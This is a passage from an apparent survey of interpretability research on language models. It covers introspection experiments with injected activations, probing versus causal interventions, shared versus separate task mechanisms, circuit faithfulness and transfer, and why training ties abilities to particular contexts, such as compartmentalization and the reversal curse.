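An injection could make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this problem in small models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked for it with control questions. Under the correct description, injections moved the answers to questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, by less than 0.2 points. Answers to questions of taste or definition, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by up to 8 points. Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and with several documents these answers moved more than the answer about injection.

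The obvious questions are a weak test on their own because even a large effect on them can look like no effect. With the document on introspection, an injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 80, but the same multiplication would raise a 0.001 percent chance of "yes" to only 0.08 percent. The snake questions are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that part of the shift comes from a general effect on uncertain answers. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors is a better control. Over 16 of the prompts, noise raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average, while concept vectors raised it by 21.1.

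*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone, and it must come from a representation about those states. *Latent Introspection* meets the first condition because the text never changes. The second is harder to meet. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of its activations passes a threshold would detect many injections without representing its own states as such.

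Singh and colleagues also ran trials in which they put "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt and injected nothing into the activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections above chance, often labelled these trials as injections too. They still couldn't tell the two apart when given a separate option for prompt manipulation, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not run this test, but they point out that a prompt also changes internal states, so a model could detect the change and be wrong about its source.

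Lederman and Mahowald's results also suggest that models can detect a general sign of something abnormal without identifying the injected concept. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8 percent of cases, whatever the researchers had injected. A general sign like this could not indicate which of nine concepts was injected, so it can't fully explain Qwen-32B's results. But the injected concept may have persisted in the stored activations, where later layers could match it to the list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this possibility and claim only "concept-specific intervention reporting". In Qwen-32B, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (a correlation of 0.68), but the correlation was not significant in the larger models.

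The ability to report an injection is therefore context-bounded in all three models, and strongly so in Qwen-32B. Whether it counts as introspection depends on the underlying mechanism, which the study did not examine.

### Word emphasis and supernatural endings

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, found a gap between internal states and answers without altering any activations. They used audiobook recordings in which software had labelled each word with one of three levels of emphasis, based on pitch, loudness and duration. They trained linear probes to predict the level from Qwen3.8 27B's activations as it read the text, and separately asked the model for the level.

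| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the best layer | 66.7% |
| Probe on the first layer, where words have no context | 62.9% |
| Prompt with 500 examples | 62.0% |
| Each word's most common label | 62.0% |
| Prompt without examples | 58.6% |

The probe on the best layer beats the same probe on the first by 3.8 points, so the model's processing of context adds information about emphasis. When prompted, the model does no better than a lookup of each word's usual label. Adjusting its answers for badly placed cut-offs between emphasis levels raised accuracy only to 62.3 percent, and asking the model which words a reader would say longest and loudest didn't help.

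But the answers do contain some of this information. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took words that readers emphasise in some sentences but not in others and measured how often each method ranked an emphasised use above an unemphasised use of the same word. The probe did so 69 percent of the time, the prompted model 63 percent and the probe without context 52 percent. The prompted model's lead over the probe without context was therefore more than half as large as the full probe's.

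The rest may not be a hidden ability. Two people reading the same text aloud agreed on only 63.8 percent of the labels, so there is often no single right answer. The probe learned the patterns in these recordings from some 116,000 labelled utterances, while the model may have answered with a different but reasonable reading. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think this is the most likely explanation. They also stress that "represented" means only that a trained classifier can recover the information, not that the model can use it when it writes.

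Sometimes a direct request is enough to reveal an ability that ordinary answers don't show. *Learned but Not Expressed* tested models that could describe supernatural solutions when asked, but found none in 150 stories and 150 replies giving advice. The contrast is large, but one person classified all the replies and counted doubtful cases as ordinary. The direct requests also asked for a list of examples, which is a different task from ending a story with a supernatural solution. The study did not examine the models' activations, so it is better evidence about what models tend to write than about abilities that only their internal states reveal.

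### Readable information may go unused

A probe can succeed because it has learned the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as type 17, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. A probe can learn random labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its accuracies on the two tasks.

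| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good at identifying parts of speech, but the second could have memorised most of its answers. The logit lens avoids this problem because it isn't trained on the task.

High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a probe found the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1 percent. By the end of initial training, the probe scored 99.1 percent and the model 89.6 percent. The early gap doesn't establish a hidden ability,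 because the probe also scored above chance, at 37.2 percent, on an untrained network with random weights, which has no abilities. The change leaves a trace as it spreads through the layers, and the probe can detect it.

The size of the gap also depends on the set-up. When Rubin and colleagues altered layer 6 of the finished model instead of the first layer, its accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 percent.

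The signal in *Latent Introspection* is harder to dismiss as a trace of this kind. The logit lens applies the model's own final step to the middle layers, so those layers must already have turned the trace into something close to the word "yes". But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test whether changing that signal changes the answer.

### Changing the internal state

Researchers usually answer the objection by making that change. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions in the activations that the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether the model, BERT, could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before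 any removal was about 94 percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | BERT after removing the property | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT evidently relies on parts of speech to predict words, but removing information about phrase boundaries did not make its predictions worse, even though a probe could read those boundaries well. Across six properties, how accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate significantly with how much the model relied on it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. In these tests, BERT could also see the words it was predicting. When they hid the words, removing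 information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for removing random information.

Removing a property from a model's activations can leave some of it behind, because the model may store it in a form that linear probes can't read, then recover it in later layers. In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) therefore adjust the activations until a probe, which can be nonlinear, reads a different value. They count a model as competent to the extent that its output changes when they alter a property that matters to the task and stays the same when they alter one that doesn't. Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is attempting a task uses the same logic, but changes the prompt instead of the activations.

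Any such intervention may miss part of its target or damage something else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores both and combines them:

reliability = 2CS / (C + S),

where C is how completely the intervention changes the target and S how well it spares other properties. If C is 1 and S is 0.2, reliability is only 0.33. An intervention that does nothing spares everything, but its reliability is zero.

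Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, combined a probe with several of these checks. They gave eight models 80 yes-or-no questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models answered 35 to 53 percent correctly. A linear probe trained only on questions that agree with common sense recovered the right answer at least 96.9 percent of the time in every model, with a selectivity of 30 to 36 points. The logit lens scored only 50 to 58 percent at the same depth, so the information was not yet in the form of an answer.

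Ding and Zhang then intervened on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the direction that separates a causal question from its reverse eliminated 96 percent of the difference between the model's outputs for the two, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction. However, they tested this on 30 pairs of commonsense questions, and the gap between probe and answer appears on the other kind of question. Pushing the activations along the direction did not reliably change the model's answers.

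Another experiment used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Copying the whole hidden state from a matched commonsense question corrected 24 of the 42 answers the model got wrong. However, the copied state may have included the other question's answer. The result shows that a different internal state can produce the right word, but not that the model could have used the information it already had.

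Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, give more direct evidence of information that fails to reach an answer. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words and asked three models for its label, or "none" if nothing had changed. In each model, one or two attention heads helped select the position, and a separate group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported any position. When Zou and colleagues replaced that group's outputs with outputs from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even when the other heads still supplied the position. They chose the heads using digits as labels, and the effects held on average when they also used letters and words. But they created this gap between information and answer by intervening, and they tested only the concepts that each model located best, so the study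 doesn't show how often such gaps arise without intervention.

A probe can miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects. In its middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions changed the model's count, although probes could barely read the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count at those positions, but changing the activations had no effect on the model's count.

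## Do different prompts for one task use the same internal mechanism?

When a model does a task well under one prompt and badly under another, it may be using the same internal mechanism both times, with the second prompt activating it too weakly. Or it may have a separate mechanism for each prompt, one of which works less well. Either would produce the same scores, so researchers have to compare what happens inside the network under each prompt.

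### Two hypotheses

Suppose a model names capital cities reliably when asked for them, but less reliably when the prompt only lists examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The two hypotheses predict different results in three kinds of test.

| Test | One shared mechanism | Separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap: find the parts of the network that matter under each prompt | Mostly the same parts | Mostly different parts |
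| Patching: copy internal activity from a successful prompt of one style into a failed prompt of the other | Often repairs the failure | Seldom repairs it |
| Transfer: keep only the parts found with one prompt and run the other | The model still succeeds | The model fails |

Two prompts can also share only part of a mechanism. For instance, a model might recognise the task differently for each prompt but look up the city in the same way, so we should expect some results to fall between the two columns.

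### Activation patching

Activation patching tests what a part of the network causes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, illustrate it with opposites:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", and save the output of each attention head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with unrelated pairs, "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". Nothing in this prompt suggests that the answer should be "dirty".
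3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replacing one head's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how much the probability of "dirty" changes:

effect = P(dirty | corrupted prompt, head replaced) − P(dirty | corrupted prompt).

If the probability rises from 3 to 15 percent, the head's effect is 12 percentage points. Researchers usually average the saved output over many clean prompts so that it carries information about the task rather than one particular answer.

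In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) describe the reverse procedure, which copies activity from the corrupted run into the clean one and measures the damage. The two directions can give different results. If another head can take over, damaging one head may change little, even though restoring it in the corrupted run would help.

### Function vectors from examples and instructions

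Todd and colleagues (2024) used patching to build function vectors, which are compact signals that make a model perform a task. They found the heads with the largest patching effects, averaged each head's output over successful prompts for a task t, and added up the averages:

v<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>h</sub> ā<sub>h</sub>(t),

where h runs over the chosen heads. Adding the vector for capitals to the model's hidden state while it reads only "Egypt" makes "Cairo" a more likely answer.

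Todd and colleagues used prompts with worked examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to instructions for about 50 simple tasks. They corrupted each instruction by replacing it with unrelated text of similar length and probability, such as a Wikipedia passage or an instruction for another task. The resulting vectors improved accuracy on questions given without instructions or examples, from below 20 percent to above 50 percent in the best models.

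But the top heads for instructions and examples were mostly different. Of the top 20 for each style, 7 were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, both before and after instruction tuning. Two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but larger than chance. Noise in the ranking is unlikely to explain the difference, because the top heads for instructions changed little when Davidson and colleagues varied the length of the instructions or the kind of unrelated text.

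They also built mixed vectors, using the heads found with one prompt style and those heads' average outputs under the other. If both styles used the same mechanism, it shouldn't matter which one was used to select the heads. But in most tests, heads selected with instructions and combined with outputs from examples worked better than heads selected with examples and combined with outputs from instructions. Apparently, the heads that matter for instructions play a minor part when the prompt gives examples, but a larger one than the heads that matter for examples play when it gives instructions.

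Adding both vectors together usually raised accuracy more than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice did about as well in some tests, so part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues also say they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed.

### Heads whose output names the task

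Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a common representation by a different method. They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head to see which words scored highest. A lexical task head is one whose output describes the task. For a head to count for a prompt, at least one of its ten highest-scoring words must be on a list of words for the task, such as "city" or "capital". For it to count for a style of prompt, it must pass this test on at least a tenth of the prompts in that style.

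In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head in layer 16 favoured "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list of countries with their capitals. The list contains no word for city, so the head can't simply have copied it from the prompt. Across 17 simple tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73 percent of these lexical task heads, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly.

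The criterion is lenient, and a shared head may carry different signals. For example, the same head in layer 16 favours "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. Yang and colleagues therefore used patching to test the signal itself. They averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one style, multiplied the average by a scaling factor, and inserted it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:".

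Averages from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, although related tasks use some of the same heads. These results are better evidence for a common signal than the 73 percent overlap. The signal's importance varies by task, since patching recovered between about 10 and 90 percent of performance. For tasks at the lower end, other parts of the network must account for most of the performance.

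### Weak signals and competing tasks

Yang and colleagues then asked whether these heads explain why some prompts fail. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at naming opposites could differ by a factor of four between prompts. Successful prompts tended to activate more lexical task heads and activate them more strongly. Adding examples to a prompt also tended to strengthen the heads, and in 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or their strength.

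Yang and colleagues tested whether a stronger signal causes better answers. They took prompts that the model had failed and replaced the heads' outputs with a scaled-up average of their outputs on successful prompts. This corrected some of the failures. It also caused more of the retrieval heads, a second group whose output favours the answer ("Tokyo") rather than the task, to favour the right answer.

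The model could therefore do the task on those prompts once it received a strong enough signal, as the shared-mechanism hypothesis predicts. But the inserted signal works somewhat like a hint, since it identifies the task for the rest of the network, and a hint can help even when the original failure had another cause. The signal can also be too strong. In a test on programming problems, a moderate boost to the heads for Python made the model write Python instead of JavaScript 90 percent of the time, while a larger boost made it repeat the word "Python".

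Some prompts fail because they also activate another task. Yang and colleagues gave the model "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", intending it to name the car's maker, Dodge. But North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country, and the model answered "America". Compared with unambiguous prompts, prompts with this example activated the heads for naming a maker less and the heads for naming a country more.

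A second test used pairs of numbers. The examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4 show that the task is to pick the even number, and the model did so 94 percent of the time. With [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, the rule could also be to pick the first number, and accuracy fell to 0. A model that picks the first number answers 1 when given [1, 6]. That answer fits the examples equally well but counts as wrong, so the zero reflects a different reading of the task and doesn't show whether the model can recognise even numbers. The internal evidence is weaker here than for the missile, because the heads linked to even numbers promoted words like "pair" and "duo", which fit any list of two numbers.

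### How both findings can be true

Yang and colleagues found little overlap between their lexical task heads and the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the two studies looked at largely different heads. A model can therefore represent the same task in at least two ways, one of which varies more with the style of the prompt.

Davidson and colleagues found that the attention heads used for both instructions and examples tend to be in later layers, where their outputs under the two prompt styles are also more alike. This fits a model that identifies the task in different ways but uses some of the same components to carry it out.

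Opiełka and colleagues found a similar division between question formats. They built function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, using open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Yet both came from the same heads, so a head can matter in both formats and send a different signal in each.

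Next, they searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts involved the same relation, regardless of format. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In all four models tested, none of the top five concept-vector heads were among the top five function-vector heads.

Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors by giving Llama-3.1-70B a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty →". Without an added vector, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2 percent. The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers added a vector for opposites.

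| Prompts that the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 points |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet. The opening bracket begins an answer such as "(a)". The function vectors carried both the format and the relation, while the concept vectors carried mainly the relation.

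Concept vectors could strengthen a task when the prompt already contained the relation, but had little effect when it didn't. Opiełka and colleagues don't know whether the concept heads feed into the function-vector heads or work alongside them as a backup. The model has a representation that stays the same across formats, but that representation doesn't seem to be the main cause of its answers.

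### Circuits and faithfulness

Patching one head at a time doesn't show how the parts work together, so researchers also look for circuits. They describe the network as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process each position separately), and its edges are the paths along which one node's output reaches another. A circuit is a small part of this graph that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task on its own.

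Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual method. Researchers score how much each edge matters on each example, average the scores over all the examples, and keep the highest-scoring edges. They then switch off the rest of the network, or feed it activity from a different prompt, and measure the circuit's faithfulness:

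f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for a particular wrong one, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything switched off, including the circuit. If m is 5 for G, −1 for ∅ and 4 for C, faithfulness is 5/6, or about 0.83. It exceeds 1 if the circuit does better than the full model and is negative if the circuit does worse than ∅.

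### One faithful circuit can mix two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues showed that high faithfulness doesn't imply a single mechanism. They used addition, such as 10 + 50, and a very different task in which the model reads which object is in which box and must name the object in one of them. They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using each task alone and then an equal mixture of the two, keeping the top 5 percent of edges each time.

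| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and boxes are nearly useless on each other's task, but the mixed circuit works on both because its edges are chosen by their average scores. Suppose an edge scores 10 on every addition problem and 0 on every box problem. Its average in the mixture is 5, which may still be enough to put it in the top 5 percent. The same holds for edges that matter only for boxes. The circuit then contains both mechanisms, with different edges used for each task.

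Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28 percent were in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the boxes circuit, and 2 percent in neither. So the mixed circuit has only 43 percent of the addition circuit's edges but is just as faithful on addition. Either most edges in the addition circuit were unnecessary, or other edges could replace them.

A faithful circuit found on many prompts for one task may combine more than one mechanism. If the model uses one mechanism when the prompt gives instructions and another when it gives examples, a circuit found on a mixture of these prompts will look like a single mechanism that works in both contexts.

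### Circuits for variants of a task

Rai and colleagues therefore looked for circuits for each of 32 variants of four tasks. The variants differed in complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". Its variants included sentences with three people and sentences with letters as names.

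For two variants i and j, the loss from using the circuit for i on variant j is

Δ<sub>i→j</sub> = f(C<sub>j</sub>, D<sub>j</sub>) − f(C<sub>i</sub>, D<sub>j</sub>),

where D<sub>j</sub> is a set of test prompts for j. A circuit transfers if the loss is within the range expected from noise. The table shows the 136 pairs, over three models.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
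|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One-way transfer can mean that one mechanism includes another. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two did not work for adding three. The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. For these pairs, Rai and colleagues also grouped the prompts by their edge scores, without using labels for which variant each prompt came from. Between 87 and 100 percent of the prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50 percent under random grouping.

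The totals depend heavily on the box task, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. In the other 35 pairs, circuits transferred both ways in 15, one way in 16 and neither way in 4. The criterion also counts any loss greater than the noise as a failure, however small. Some losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for the first object in the text had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

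Many of these variants change the problem as well as its context. For example, finding the eighth object is a different problem from finding the first, as is adding three numbers instead of two. The results show that a model can process similar problems differently, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when only the wording changes.

Overlap alone would not have been enough to tell which circuits transfer. The median overlap, meaning the share of two circuits' combined edges that appear in both, was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

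### Different circuits for the same prompts

Low overlap is hard to interpret because a single context can yield very different circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2, a small early model. After finding one circuit, they searched for a second, penalising edges used by the first. Each circuit chose the right name every time with the rest of the network switched off. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, or 4.1 percent of the distinct edges across both. With another search method, changing only the names in the prompts produced different circuits.

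Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can have many mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use. A researcher who found one of those two circuits under one prompt and the other under a different prompt might have wrongly concluded that the prompts use separate mechanisms.

But a very small overlap can include the most important edges. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for this task. Of the 7,382 edges that were in at least one circuit, only 11 were in all 20. With those 11 edges alone, the model chose the right name more than 90 percent of the time. When Chen and colleagues excluded three of the 11 from the search, it no longer found a circuit that scored above 80 percent on the whole task. With the same three edges excluded, it still found good circuits when they split the sentences by the order of the names and searched each group separately. Whether a model seems to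 have a common core therefore depends partly on which prompts count as one task.

### Parts that every task uses

High overlap can mislead too, because some parts of a network matter for almost everything. Li and Subramani measured this for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the top 10 percent of parts as that example's circuit, C<sub>i</sub>. The task's circuit, S, contained the parts that appeared in at least half of these. They then calculated two quantities:

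reuse = the average of |S ∩ C<sub>i</sub>| / |C<sub>i</sub>|,

specificity gap = the drop in accuracy when the task loses its own circuit − the average drop when it loses another task's circuit.

High reuse means that the same parts recur from example to example. Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 59 on average. The gap is only 1 point, so the addition circuit isn't specific to addition.

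| Parts | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons in feed-forward blocks | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large parts are consistent but not specific, while circuits made of neurons are specific but not consistent. A second method of scoring the parts gave the same contrast, with gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, of which 14 were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads. These shared parts probably do general work that any task needs, though Li and Subramani examined only the attention heads in detail.

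The choice of scoring method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. At the level of large parts, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

Two prompts may overlap no more than unrelated tasks do when they share 70 percent of the large model parts they use. They may also overlap at least as much as two examples under the same prompt, even if they share only 4 percent of their neurons. The 73 percent that Yang and colleagues report is more informative, because they found that unrelated tasks often use different lexical task heads and that the patched signal from a related task didn't work as a substitute.

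### From scores to mechanisms

A model that does equally well in every context may still use several mechanisms. The function vectors for opposites differ between open and multiple-choice questions, yet both can contribute to correct answers. Training may also store separate versions of an ability for different contexts, which is called compartmentalization. If each version works well, the model's scores will look the same as if it used a single mechanism.

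A model that does well in only some contexts may still have only one mechanism for the task. Yang and colleagues fixed some failures by strengthening a signal that successful prompts also produce. A competing task can lower a score too, even if the mechanism for the intended task works whenever the prompt is clear.

If a model uses the same mechanism for a task in every context, removing a dangerous ability under one prompt should also remove it under the others. If it uses several, the ability may survive in contexts that nobody tested, and an improvement in one context may not carry over to the rest.

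A researcher can decide between the hypotheses by using the same method to find circuits for two samples of prompts from one context and one sample from another. If the two circuits from the first context differ from each other as much as they differ from the circuit for the second, the difference between contexts is no evidence of separate mechanisms. The researcher can then test each circuit on the other context's prompts to see whether it transfers, and patch between the contexts, with a related task as a control, to see whether they share a signal. Separate mechanisms are the better explanation if circuits transfer well within each context but not between them, and patching between the contexts doesn't help.

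## Why does training tie some abilities to one context?

Training may produce separate mechanisms for the same task when the data present the same content in several forms and the model learns each form separately. A model may also learn a fact in a way that lets it answer only one kind of question, acquire an ability before ordinary prompts can activate it, or learn a behaviour together with the prompt that accompanied it.

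### The same content in several forms

*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) uses the term for treating different presentations of the same content as partly or wholly distinct. In the worst case, a model learns the same facts in English and Swahili as if they were two subjects. Learning is slower because each presentation benefits only from its own share of the data, and storing the content separately takes up more room in the network.

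To study the worst case, Howe and Wingate made copies of English that look entirely different to a model. A model reads text as a list of token numbers. Their vocabulary had V = 16,384 tokens, and in copy j they replaced each number t with

jV + t.

If "apple" is token 500 in copy 0, it is token 16,884 in copy 1. The copies have the same grammar and facts, but at the start of training the model has no information that the two tokens stand for the same word.

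They trained models with 1.1 million to about 1 billion weights, splitting the text evenly among up to eight copies. With eight copies, a model of 42 million weights needed 5.0 times as many steps to reach a given loss as it did with one copy. More copies also left the models with a higher loss at the end of training.

When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens identical starting values, the models learned as efficiently as with one copy, even though the values could diverge during training. A shared solution was therefore possible, but training didn't find it from an ordinary random start.

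Real languages share names, numerals and patterns of grammar, which should make it easier for a model to apply what it learns in one language to another. Howe and Wingate trained models of 87 to 620 million weights on English and Chinese Wikipedia. The bilingual models did only slightly better than models with a separate vocabulary for each language, and lagged behind English-only models, which had seen twice as much English by the same step. The Chinese text apparently did little to help with English. But English and Chinese have few tokens in common, so separating their vocabularies is a small change. The larger models were also undertrained, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about models at greater scale.

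When a model stores different forms of the same information separately, an ability can become context-bounded if one form is rare or if the forms compete for capacity. Howe and Wingate created this competition by training models with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people, written as biographies, as questions and answers, or both.

| Training text | Facts recalled when continuing a biography |
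|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, with separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Both formats, with one vocabulary | 18.8% |

The models trained on both formats answered almost every query correctly when it was phrased as a question. The last model's recall was therefore strongly context-bounded, even though it had been trained on the same facts in both formats. Howe and Wingate chose the number of people to fill a small network's capacity, so a larger network might have room for both formats.

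### Translations that don't help

Training on parallel text, which presents the same passage in two forms, may not join the forms together. Howe and Wingate turned part of the training data into such pairs. Their models of 15 million weights quickly learned to translate between copies almost perfectly, but for most numbers of copies, the models got no better at predicting ordinary text. The loss dropped sharply only with eight copies, once there was enough parallel text. Howe and Wingate call this sudden drop a phase transition.

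The pattern was similar at about 1 billion weights. A model trained on eight copies, with at most a quarter of the data in pairs, gave the correct token a probability typically 30 to 36 percent lower than a model trained on one copy did. When at least half the data came in pairs, the shortfall was 17 to 21 percent. With two copies, adding parallel text slightly increased the shortfall, from 14 to 21 percent.

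Two other remedies depended on the number of copies. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold from eight copies to six when three-quarters of the data were pairs. An extra training objective that rewarded similar internal states for matching texts removed more than 80 percent of the penalty with six or eight copies, about 26 percent with four and none with two. Howe and Wingate don't know why sharing is harder to produce with fewer copies. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting, but they show that a model can translate well between two forms without using what it learns in one to improve in the other.

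### Facts that work in one direction

In 2024, Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that start from B and ask for A. A model could learn "Plato taught Aristotle" and still be unable to say who taught Aristotle.

Language models learn to predict the next token, so the sentence about Plato trains them to produce "Aristotle" after "Plato taught", but not "Plato" when given "Aristotle". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes a proof that, in a simplified one-layer model, training on "A is B" strengthens only the connection from A to B. In that model, the probability of the forward answer approaches one, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above chance.

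The models may understand that "taught" and "was taught by" are inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated this understanding from word order in controlled experiments and found that word order caused the reversal failures. When the training data included both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly the same.

A model that learns to answer questions about a fact in both directions may still store the fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. On facts about invented celebrities, BERT-Large answered 86.4 percent of reverse questions correctly and Gemma-3 4B answered 45.0 percent. Both scored zero if training never made them predict the name that came first in the sentence. The models' internal states for a fact and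 its reverse stayed far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, much as Howe and Wingate's models did with copies of a language. However, they compared states in which the model was about to produce different names, so some distance is to be expected.

### Putting the fact back into the prompt

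In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that the reversal curse is one case of a wider problem, which is that neural networks mostly learn what helps with their current task. Latent learning, by contrast, means picking up information that is irrelevant to the current task but useful for a later one. The term comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze, and later went straight to its food or water when they needed it.

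Their clearest test used 4,096 codebooks, which each assigned codes to the same 40 symbols. The models were trained on the complete codebooks and on examples of encoding messages, but for some codebooks, certain symbols never appeared in the messages. The trained models could encode these missing symbols when the codebook was in the prompt. Without it, they almost always failed, even though they could recite the codebook from memory.

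Lampinen and colleagues then added a retrieval system that placed the relevant training document in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. This largely fixed both the codebook and reversal failures. Under the reasonable-prompt criterion, such a prompt is like the French–English dictionary because it supplies the missing fact. The model's success with it shows that the model can reverse a fact or apply a code, but not that it can get the information from its own weights.

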